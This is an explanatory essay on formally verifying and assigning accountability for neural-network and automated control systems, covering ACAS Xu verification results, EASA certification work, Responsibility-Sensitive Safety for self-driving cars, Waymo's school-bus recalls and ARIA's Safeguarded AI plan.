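### What Reluplex established in 2017

Before Reluplex, specialised tools could handle networks with 10 or 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu prototype, and the table lists six of them. The times are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex returned an answer.

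| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a threshold | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
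| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | no answer for 1 network | – |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | false for 1 network | 11 hours |

The last counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Signs of this discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. But they decided that the 35 failures in the second row were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. This may be acceptable, but the developers relaxed the requirement after seeing the software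 fail it, and a regulator would want to know who made that decision and on what grounds.

Reluplex's proofs are also subject to rounding error, because exact fractions would have made the calculations at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

### How far the tools have come

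The ACAS Xu checks are now a standard exercise for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 contest between 13 verifiers that included 186 ACAS Xu checks, each with a limit of 116 seconds. When researchers first ran these checks, some took days and some never finished.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, refines the kind of quick estimate that gave *y* ≤ 3 in the two-unit example. It calculates upper and lower bounds layer by layer on a graphics processor, tightens them, and splits the problem into cases only where the bounds are still too loose. This has allowed verifiers to attempt much larger networks. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in the 2026 contest, an image classifier, has 138 million.

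However, a network's size is a poor guide to what the tools can prove about it. The properties for that image classifier concern small changes to one photograph at a time, in some cases to a single pixel. The organisers of that benchmark cut vision transformers down to two or three layers to make them manageable. The best tool can fail even on networks trained to be easy to verify. In one set of 60,000 checks on image classifiers, α,β-CROWN gave no answer in 2,994, despite having 1,000 seconds for each check. Its failure rate on the hardest network was 14%.

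A regulator would also need to know whether the tools are reliable. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers often do not know the right answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample, which is easy to check. A false proof could go unnoticed if no competitor finds a counterexample, so the contest includes some networks in which researchers have hidden violations. Rounding also complicates the scoring. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a tiny margin, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. The 2026 rules require the input of a counterexample to meet the limits exactly. If the network's output misses its limits by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers no longer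 use its answer to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Both tools can therefore still receive credit for opposite answers. The result in borderline cases can also depend on the software that runs the network.

Two researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months. The tool may be excellent, but hardly anyone will have read its code closely. A certificate that a small, separate program could check would matter more to a regulator than the tool's origin. Katz and colleagues listed such certificates as future work in 2017.

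*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that many verifiers now perform similarly on ACAS Xu but differ widely on other control tasks. It also covers the more ambitious problem of finding every input that leads to an unsafe action. On a network for vertical collision avoidance, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region, while an approximate one found about 91% of it in 12.8 seconds. That might be enough for a developer looking for places to retrain, but a regulator would have to ask about the missing 9%.

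### Collisions despite correct advisories

Every property in the Reluplex table concerns a single decision. A network can satisfy "turn if the intruder is directly ahead" and still advise the turn too late, or advise left one second and right the next. To show that the aircraft stay apart, a verifier has to follow the loop in which each advisory changes the aircraft's course and the new course changes the next advisory. Marzari and colleagues point out that a system that behaves well at each step can still fail as small errors accumulate.

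Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the neural networks in a closed loop with a world model that makes favorable assumptions. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors are perfect. A real system has to cope with worse conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

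Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups by the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advisory, and whether the aircraft were flying level with each other or converging vertically. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see whether they would have issued the advisory that led to the collision. If not, that history was impossible and they dropped it. Otherwise they went back another second. A history that reached back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, the edge of the system's range, was a complete encounter ending in a collision.

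Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before feeding them to the networks, to keep the number of network runs finite. This makes the system behave like a large lookup table again, so a verifier can run through the entries, whatever the size or design of the network. But a proof then covers only the version with rounding. Whenever the search found a collision, they replayed it on the original networks to check that the rounding had not caused it.

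They found real collisions within a minute. In one encounter, a slow ownship began to turn as soon as the intruder came within range, and the intruder hit it anyway. In another, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Engineers usually judge collision avoidance by how much it reduces collisions across many simulated encounters, and a system can do well on that measure while causing some collisions itself. Someone injured in one of those would have a strong claim to an explanation. An investigator could start by looking up the same situations in the original table. If the table gives the same advisories, the fault is probably in its design. If not, it is probably in the compression.

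Random simulation can miss collisions that this search finds. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million, the number developers had used to evaluate the original system. A batch had about 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same height, but only 0.07 when they were converging vertically, so most of the vertical batches had none. Even 150 million simulations at the same height produced no collision with the ownship flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882.

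The method did prove that the version with rounding had no collisions in a narrower range, with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. Airliners normally cruise at lower speeds than these, so the result would be of little use to most drones. Just below this range, at 964 feet per second, the original networks again allowed a collision.

Even this proof checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each have a closing speed of 2,400 feet per second. They cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so a collision could happen between two checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets of positions in the analysis would cover the time between checks, but they did not do so in this proof.

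In another closed-loop study, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023), two verifiers guaranteed the ownship's safety in every scenario tested, using five of the same 45 networks. Both this result and Bak and Tran's can be right, because the 2023 study started from selected scenarios with some uncertainty about the aircraft's initial positions, while Bak and Tran considered every permitted speed and direction. A regulator could not tell from a certificate reading only "verified in closed loop" which kind of analysis the applicant had done.

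A safety proof depends on its assumptions about motion as much as on its choice of scenarios. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within certain bounds. When they relaxed the bounds, they found potentially unsafe encounters. After an accident, an investigator could compare the flight recorder data with those bounds to look for a model gap, as with the jammed valve in the water tank.

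### Proving when an advisory is safe

A different approach starts by trying to prove in which situations a given advisory keeps the aircraft apart, and turns to the network later. Mathematicians call an aircraft following such advisories a hybrid system, because it moves continuously while its advisories change at particular moments.

Take an invented case with vertical advisories. The intruder flies level and will pass the ownship in *t* seconds. The ownship is *h* feet above it and receives the advisory to climb at 25 feet per second or more. When they pass, the ownship will be at least *h* + 25*t* feet above the intruder. If the required gap is 100 feet, the advisory is safe whenever

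*h* + 25*t* ≥ 100.

An ownship at the intruder's height therefore needs at least 4 seconds. If the pilot may take 5 seconds to react and flies level in the meantime, the condition becomes *h* + 25(*t* − 5) ≥ 100, and the ownship needs at least 9 seconds. The assumption about pilots is visible in the formula, so someone with data on reaction times can dispute it.

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues applied hybrid-systems methods to an ACAS X controller in 2015, when it was still a lookup table. Katz and colleagues describe the work as a search for regions in which collisions cannot occur. Such a proof concerns the motion that follows an advisory, so it applies whether a table or a network issued the advisory. Katz and colleagues proposed combining the two kinds of analysis, with one proof that an advisory is safe inside a region and another that the network never issues it outside that region.

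Julian, Kochenderfer, Jeannin and colleagues did a version of this in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, so they approximated the safe regions with straight boundaries. They then trained networks on a made-up collision avoidance policy and used Reluplex to find thousands of advisories outside those regions.

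Dividing the work this way has an advantage over Bak and Tran's search. If a manufacturer retrains its network, only the check on the network has to be repeated, because the proof about motion still holds. However, some of the thousands of unsafe advisories may occur in situations that an aircraft under the system's control would never reach. Bak and Tran's counterexamples are complete flights from first contact to collision, so they are harder for a manufacturer to dismiss.

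### Boeing's network at the minimum distance

The developers of the ACAS Xu networks had a table to compare them with. There is no such reference for a network trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) summarises a study of a Boeing network trained this way. Cofer, who works for the aerospace supplier Collins, carried out the study with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev. The network had to steer around an intruder, keep at least 2,000 metres away and then return to the original course. It had already controlled an aircraft in a flight test.

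The researchers used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. They examined the moment when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart rather than whole flights. If both fly at the same speed on nearly parallel courses, with the intruder on the right and heading 2 degrees towards the ownship, the distance will shrink unless the ownship turns left by at least 2 degrees in the next second. The ownship can turn that far, because its limit is 3 degrees a second. More generally, the distance does not shrink as long as *ω* ≤ *ψ*, where *ω* is the ownship's turn in degrees (negative to the left) and *ψ* is the relative heading in degrees (negative when the intruder is converging from the right). Marabou can check this simple inequality against the network.

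The researchers found violations at every intruder angle they sampled. At the minimum distance, the ownship sometimes failed to turn away from an incoming intruder although it could have turned far enough. The researchers also tried six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach, and the network did what they expected in only one. It always turned away from an intruder that was flying in the same direction and dangerously close. The researchers suspect that the simulator rarely brought the aircraft to the minimum distance during training, so the network had little chance to learn what to do there.

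The study did not show that the aircraft would reach these situations from an ordinary start, so it is weaker evidence of the probability of an accident than Bak and Tran's encounters are. But it gives Boeing specific cases to add to the training data and an overseer specific questions to ask. In Collins's design for the flight demonstration, a separate program compared the network's plan with that of a conventional backup planner and could switch to the backup, much like a shield.

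### What the regulator can take from a proof

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment in the EU. For ordinary flight software, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement and run tests until they have exercised all of the code. Cofer explains that these checks achieve little for a neural network, because a few tests can exercise every line of its code, and no individual weight or line represents a design decision that anyone could trace to a requirement. A network can therefore pass both checks and still contain unwanted behaviour.

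EASA addresses this with learning assurance, which extends the evidence to the data and the training. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training data are complete and representative of those conditions, and then examines the trained network for three qualities. Cofer describes these as generalisation (it handles new inputs between the training examples), stability (small disturbances do not cause large changes in the output) and robustness (it handles inputs near the edge of its operating conditions).

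In a joint project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023, EASA and Collins investigated what formal methods could add. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, these methods can help a developer assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, all of which correspond to objectives in EASA's guidance. EASA and Collins recommend no particular tool and conclude that the methods need further development to handle large models with many inputs.

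The project's test case was more modest than collision avoidance: a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, for use by maintenance staff on the ground. The same task appears in the verification contest, where Ladner and colleagues describe the properties. One limits how far the estimate may move when sensor readings change by 5% to 40%. Another concerns monotonicity, which presumably means that signs of greater wear should not lengthen the predicted life. Both apply only near examples drawn from the test data. A proof covers infinitely many inputs around each example but not the inputs that lie between these regions, so the regulator still needs to know how the developer chose the examples.

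Formal methods also can't establish that the training data resemble real traffic. ForMuLA also relied on statistical methods to assess data quality. A verifier can't detect a gap in the specification either. The ACAS Xu networks could satisfy most of the Reluplex properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision.

Cofer thinks a developer could get a small network with a few numerical inputs approved even for the most safety-critical functions by combining full learning assurance with formal methods, mathematical argument or extremely dense testing. ACAS Xu is his example of a simple operating domain. He does not expect large image-processing networks to meet the same standard yet. EASA later set up a research project, MLEAP, to evaluate methods and tools for learning assurance, and chose drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu as one of its three test cases.

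### Rules still in preparation

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, link this work to the part of the AI Act that contains the duties on logging and human oversight. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal and opened a three-month consultation. The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the regulations for particular areas of aviation. That proposal would need its own consultation, so detailed requirements for manufacturers seem unlikely before 2027.

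The technical detail will come largely from industry. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has worked since 2019 on guidelines, named ED-324 and ARP6983, for developing and certifying aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

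EASA's first proposal covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without them. It leaves reinforcement learning for later. The ACAS Xu networks learned from the scores in a table, so their training method falls within the proposal's scope, although a drone that carries out the advisories without a person may not. Boeing's network falls outside it. The industry committee plans a separate report on what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target date of June 2027. Until then, a manufacturer using reinforcement learning can show a regulator counterexamples, but has no agreed standard for how many it must eliminate.

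## Self-driving cars: traffic rules as formulas and the question of fault

After an accident, a self-driving car can leave investigators a detailed recording of its movements, though they can't question it as they would a human driver. *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rizaldi and Althoff, 2015) proposed translating traffic rules into formulas so that a program could check the recording and determine whether the car had broken the law. The program doesn't need access to the driving software because it checks only how the car moved.

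### Checking a recording against the Vienna Convention

Rizaldi and Althoff took five motorway rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a widely ratified 1968 treaty, and wrote them as formulas that can be checked against a recording of a drive. The recording, which they call a trace, contains the position, orientation, speed and acceleration of the car and the vehicles around it, along with the car's lane and the state of its brake lights. One formula requires that at every moment, if the car's acceleration is negative, its brake lights are on. Even one second contains infinitely many moments, so the checker divides the trace into a finite number of stretches, separated by events such as a light switching on, and checks each stretch. They proved that this procedure gives the right answer for the brake-light rule. They did not formalise another part of the same rule, that drivers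 should brake only for safety reasons, because they found "safety reasons" too abstract.

Even short traffic rules can be mistranslated into formulas. Drivers must keep to the rightmost lane except when overtaking, and priority vehicles are exempt. As printed, the formula requires the rightmost lane whenever the car is not a priority vehicle *or* is not overtaking. An ordinary car is never a priority vehicle, so the formula never allows it to overtake. The "or" should be an "and". The speed-limit formula requires a car to stay below the limit, so a car travelling at exactly the limit violates it.

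The formula for avoiding damage to others has a more serious problem. It requires that the space the car occupies never overlap with that of another road user. If a lorry runs into a stationary car, both vehicles violate the formula, so it detects the collision but does not help decide who caused it. Rizaldi and Althoff argue that nobody can hold a car responsible for a collision if it provably follows all the rules. Under this formula, their claim is true only because a car that follows all the rules never has a collision.

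### Overtaking, from the German traffic code to a trace

A later team that included legal scholars, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, worked on the German rules for overtaking. A driver who moves into the left lane must not endanger anyone following in it, and must return to the right lane "as soon as possible". The team wrote these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. With G meaning "at every moment", two of the formulas are

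G (begins overtaking → safe distance to the rear)

G (merges back ↔ safe to return).

The double arrow means that the car merges back when it is safe to do so, and only then.

The team then had to define each phrase in terms of positions and speeds. Overtaking begins when the car first touches the lane divider and ends when it is fully back in its original lane. To define "endangered", the legal scholars consulted court decisions and commentaries. The driver behind may have to slow down, but must be able to do so without a collision. The team therefore defined a distance as safe if the following vehicle can react and stop in time when the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can.

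In a simulated test of the formulas, a car starting at 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) overtook another travelling at a constant 11.1 m/s (40 km/h). The overtaking car touched the lane divider after 0.8 seconds and began to merge back after 7.3 seconds. According to the checker, it broke only the rule on merging, because it could have returned sooner.

The team assumes that every driver reacts within 1 second and can brake at 8 m/s². The slower car then needs 18.8 metres to react and brake to a stop, and the faster one ahead needs 17.4 metres to brake, so a gap of 1.4 metres counts as safe. If the overtaking car held its starting speed, it had that gap after about 4.5 seconds and then spent nearly three seconds in the left lane illegally. Few sensible drivers would pull in 1.4 metres ahead of another car. Replacing the double arrow with a single one, so that the car merges only if it is safe, makes the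 run lawful, but would also allow a car to stay in the left lane forever. Rizaldi and colleagues mention a richer logic that could allow a fixed time for merging, but somebody would have to choose that time.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found several such partial translations but no comprehensive formal set of traffic rules.

### A following distance that assigns fault

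In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) started from the question of fault instead. They worked at Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises one interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others.

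Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because test driving could not supply enough evidence. They thought society would expect a self-driving car to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, who have roughly one fatal accident per million hours in the United States. Demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and a change to the software would mean starting again. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. At that rate, 30 billion miles would take nearly 290 years.

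The simplest RSS rule is not to hit someone from behind. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

*d* = *v*ᵣ·*ρ* + ½·*a*·*ρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *ρ*·*a*)² / (2·*b*_min) − *v*_f² / (2·*b*_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car and *v*_f the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is *ρ*, and *a* is the most it may accelerate during that time. After responding, it brakes at *b*_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *b*_max.

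The formula describes the worst case that these assumptions allow. The front car brakes as hard as allowed and stops after a distance of *v*_f²/(2·*b*_max). Meanwhile the rear car speeds up for *ρ* seconds, covering the distance in the first two terms, and then brakes as gently as allowed, covering the distance in the third. The initial gap must be at least the rear car's total distance minus the front car's.

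RSS also specifies a proper response when the gap becomes too small. The rear car must respond within *ρ* seconds and then brake at *b*_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that it never hits the car ahead resembles the one for the water tank. The rear car starts with a safe gap. If the gap later becomes unsafe, it was safe just beforehand, so the car has enough room to stop if it follows the proper response. Each dangerous episode therefore ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the proof for following distances with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, and compiled the model into code for testing in simulation.

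Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extended the rules to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users, and proved that no collisions occur if everyone follows them. Any collision therefore means that somebody broke a rule, provided the world model's assumptions hold. Under RSS, a road user is responsible for an accident if they failed to make the proper response. When a lorry runs into a stationary car, investigators can now assign fault to the lorry because only the lorry broke a rule, whereas the overlap formula treated both vehicles alike.

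*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS states its driving rules in equations of motion instead of logic, so nobody can formally derive their consequences. The paper restates the rules in deontic logic, which has symbols for obligation and permission.

### How hard will the car ahead brake?

Take two cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b*_max = 8 m/s². If the rear car promises to brake at 4 m/s² or harder,

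*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 40.4 metres.

If the following car is assumed to brake at 6 m/s² or more, the third term falls from 55.1 to 36.75 and the required gap falls to 22.0 metres. A car following at 30 metres is therefore safe under this assumption but dangerous under the earlier one.

The shorter gap lets more traffic through. If every car is 5 metres long, a lane can carry about 2,670 cars an hour with gaps of 22.0 metres, compared with about 1,590 with gaps of 40.4 metres. But if the road is wet and a car that left the shorter gap can brake at only 4 m/s², in the worst case it hits the stopped car ahead at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. Setting *b*_min is therefore a policy choice about how to weigh congestion against the risk of such crashes.

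The required gap also depends on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. If *b*_max is 10 instead of 8, every gap in the example grows by 5 metres. If it is infinite, the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and normal traffic becomes impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, since they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

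IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model has to include in common driving scenarios, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake. It does not set their values. An investigator can therefore ask a manufacturer which value of *b*_max it used, but cannot use the standard to decide whether that value was reasonable.

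### Where the formulas misjudge

A driver who brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid a child may break an RSS rule, because the front car must brake no harder than *b*_max once the gap behind it has become unsafe. If the car behind responds properly but still hits the front car, the driver who saved the child is responsible under RSS. Few courts would agree, and a careful driver would still brake that hard to avoid a child.

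Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a collision in which neither vehicle is responsible. A car is following another at a safe distance when the leading car swerves at the last moment around a vehicle stopped in the lane. The follower has no room to swerve and hits the stopped vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the leader would keep a safe distance from anything ahead. The leader broke that rule but wasn't in the collision, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are unsure whether it can be blamed. An insurer that considered only the two colliding vehicles would find neither at fault.

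Fault is harder to judge when a pedestrian is hidden. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. RSS lets a car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not dart into its path, because drivers who feared this behind every parked car could hardly move. But NHTSA noted that it was school drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A reasonable driver might well expect a child to run out there. Slowing from 29 to 18 km/h roughly halves the stopping distance, from 9.3 to 4.6 metres, for a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². RSS allows different assumptions in different places, so a regulator could require a more cautious one near schools.

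Perception errors can make a car drive unsafely and also corrupt the evidence. Suppose the formula requires a gap of 22 metres and the true gap is 21, but the sensors measure 23. The car treats the gap as safe, the trace records 23 metres, and an investigator who checks the trace against the formula finds no violation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent systems detect each object, which reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. An investigator would therefore also want a recording from the other vehicle or a roadside camera.

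Drivers also break rules for good reasons, for example by crossing a solid line to give a fallen cyclist more room. *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (Prakken, 2017) examines how far Dutch traffic law contains exceptions, conflicting rules and vague terms, which have long made law hard to formalise. A programmer can add exceptions, as in Catala, but no list is likely to cover everything that happens on a road.

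It is hard to tell how often the formulas would misjudge real traffic, because the overtaking run and the tests in *Slow Down, Move Over* were simulations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that drivers at 30 m/s commonly keep much less than 45 metres from the car ahead. At that speed, the RSS formula requires 39 metres if *b*_min is 6 and 79 metres if it is 4, with the other values unchanged. A checker would therefore probably find violations on many uneventful motorway journeys. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites a study that calibrated RSS on recordings of human driving. Calibration could reduce these false alarms, but the formula would then also reflect the habits of drivers who follow too closely.

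### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain is writing its safety standard for self-driving cars in words. The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. The government must publish a statement of safety principles to guide that decision, and in June 2026 it published a draft for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026).

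The draft requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver, who may be tired or drunk. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, responding to hazards in advance, and behaving predictably. The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it for now because British trials are too small to produce significant results and collision figures would arrive too late to help with authorisation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had a similar objection to counting miles, but they replaced the statistics with formulas rather than the descriptions of behaviour that the government chose.

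The consultation cites Waymo's finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles as evidence that self-driving cars can improve safety. The government takes this to show that current systems do better than the average driver, but it is weaker evidence that they match a careful driver.

The fourth principle requires vehicles to adapt to road and weather conditions and "maintain safe margins". A company could claim that a gap of 22 metres is safe at 20 m/s, and a critic could say that the car needs 40. The draft does not settle the dispute, but a regulator could settle it by publishing a value for *b*_min. The advantage of the draft's vagueness is that an official can take the school gates or the injured cyclist into account without waiting for someone to amend a formula.

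The draft is clearer on responsibility. A regulated body must ensure that an authorised vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test, and is responsible for the vehicle's compliance with the principles. The Act also provides for sanctions, independent investigation of incidents and a yearly public report on the performance of self-driving vehicles. This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense. But the draft leaves explainability to other parts of the framework, and it does not require anyone to record the assumptions behind a driving decision.

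An international regulation on automated driving may help, because it would require manufacturers to submit a structured safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The safety case could include a proof and its assumptions. The British government expects the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopt it.

The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. A summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the full framework. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after MPs debated the safety of automated vehicles, a professional body for the motor industry called for mandatory competence standards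 for the technicians who work on them.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American regulators deal with many faults through recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect reports it to NHTSA and offers a remedy, which for a self-driving car may be a software update. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that might enter freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). After a company committee had restricted freeway driving, Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on the recall a week later, as NHTSA's case file records. Waymo was therefore the first to judge whether its own software was defective.

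An earlier recall concerned school buses. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is stopped and displaying its stop signals, and must stay stopped, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this incident through its own monitoring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. In another case, a driverless car stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it and down the other side, past children who were getting off. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, records that NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

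In November, Austin's school district sent NHTSA a list of 19 incidents. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes one in which a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

The update may not have worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the update was an adequate remedy. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NTSB has also been investigating an incident on 12 January 2026 and similar ones in Austin.

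### Whether a formalised rule would have exposed the fault earlier

The school bus rule is far easier to formalise than "careful and competent". A first attempt might be

G (bus displays its stop signals → car comes to a stop),

but the car that stopped and then steered around the bus would satisfy it. The law also requires drivers to remain stopped, so a better formula is

G (bus displays its stop signals → car does not pass the bus).

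This specification gap matters because the defect, as Reuters describes it, let cars pass a bus after initially slowing or stopping. A test that checked only whether the car reacted to the bus could have missed it.

RSS alone might have missed it too. A car can pass a stopped bus while keeping a safe distance from every person and vehicle it can see, and RSS lets the car assume that hidden pedestrians will not run out. The school bus law exists because that assumption is unsafe around a bus. Engineers could add the law to RSS by giving children priority whenever the bus's signals are on, but they would first have to anticipate the need for it.

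The recalled versions of Waymo's software date from 20 August 2025, about a month before the first incident in the recall report's chronology. If Waymo had run the second formula on simulated encounters with buses before each release, a simulation in which a bus kept its stop arm out for long enough could have produced a counterexample before any car drove with the fault. The simulator would have had to reproduce whatever made the real cars drive on. Used as a shield, the same formula could have kept cars from passing the buses, but it might also have stranded them behind a bus with a faulty stop arm.

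The formula would have been less useful if the fault lay in perception. A car that fails to recognise a stop arm logs no stop signal, so its trace satisfies the formula however it drives. The cars' initial slowing suggests that they had detected the buses, but they might have slowed for any large stationary vehicle. An independent record would help in such cases, as the school district's list did in Austin.

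The clearest benefit would have come after the update. NHTSA could have given Waymo the formula and required it to report every violation in its driving logs, week by week, from before and after 17 November 2025. If violations had continued, the regulator could have known within weeks instead of opening a query a year later. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). But a car gets a citation only if somebody notices and reports the violation. A count from the logs, checked against recordings from the buses, would be better evidence that the fault is gone.

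## Power grids and medicine supply chains: modelling systems nobody fully knows

Nobody has a complete description of a power grid or of a medicine's route from factory to hospital, whereas one line of logic captures most of the school bus rule. A grid company's records may show a solar panel connected to the wrong wire. A drug company may depend on a decision that one employee makes by phone and never writes down. Any proof about such a system therefore starts from a description that is partly wrong. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, began paying teams to work towards such proofs in 2024, but later moved most of its effort elsewhere.

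### The plan of 2024

ARIA gave the Safeguarded AI programme £59 million. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that AI could run a system such as a power grid or supply chain better than existing methods, and with a mathematical guarantee. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a workflow that puts the Guaranteed Safe AI framework into practice.

Experts and AI models would first write a world model and a safety specification together. The AI models would extract equations from scientific papers, fit them to data and propose changes, and people would review every change, as programmers review each other's code. Other AI models would train a controller and search for a proof that it met the specification. A separate checker, simple enough for people to verify, would allow the controller to run only if the proof was valid. While the controller ran, a monitor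 would compare incoming data with the world model, especially the assumptions used in the proof.

The guarantee would have the form

for every starting condition *C* in the set *I*, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most *p*.

The probability covers things with known odds, such as ordinary equipment failures, while "for every" covers those with unknown odds, such as where an attacker might strike.

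Dalrymple's example of a specification requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The comparison with doing nothing is fair to the supplier, who should not be held responsible for all storm damage. But a grid controller that did nothing during a preventable blackout would also satisfy the specification, because nobody would be worse off than without it. The plan also calls for specifications of success at the task, which could close this gap if they covered preventing blackouts.

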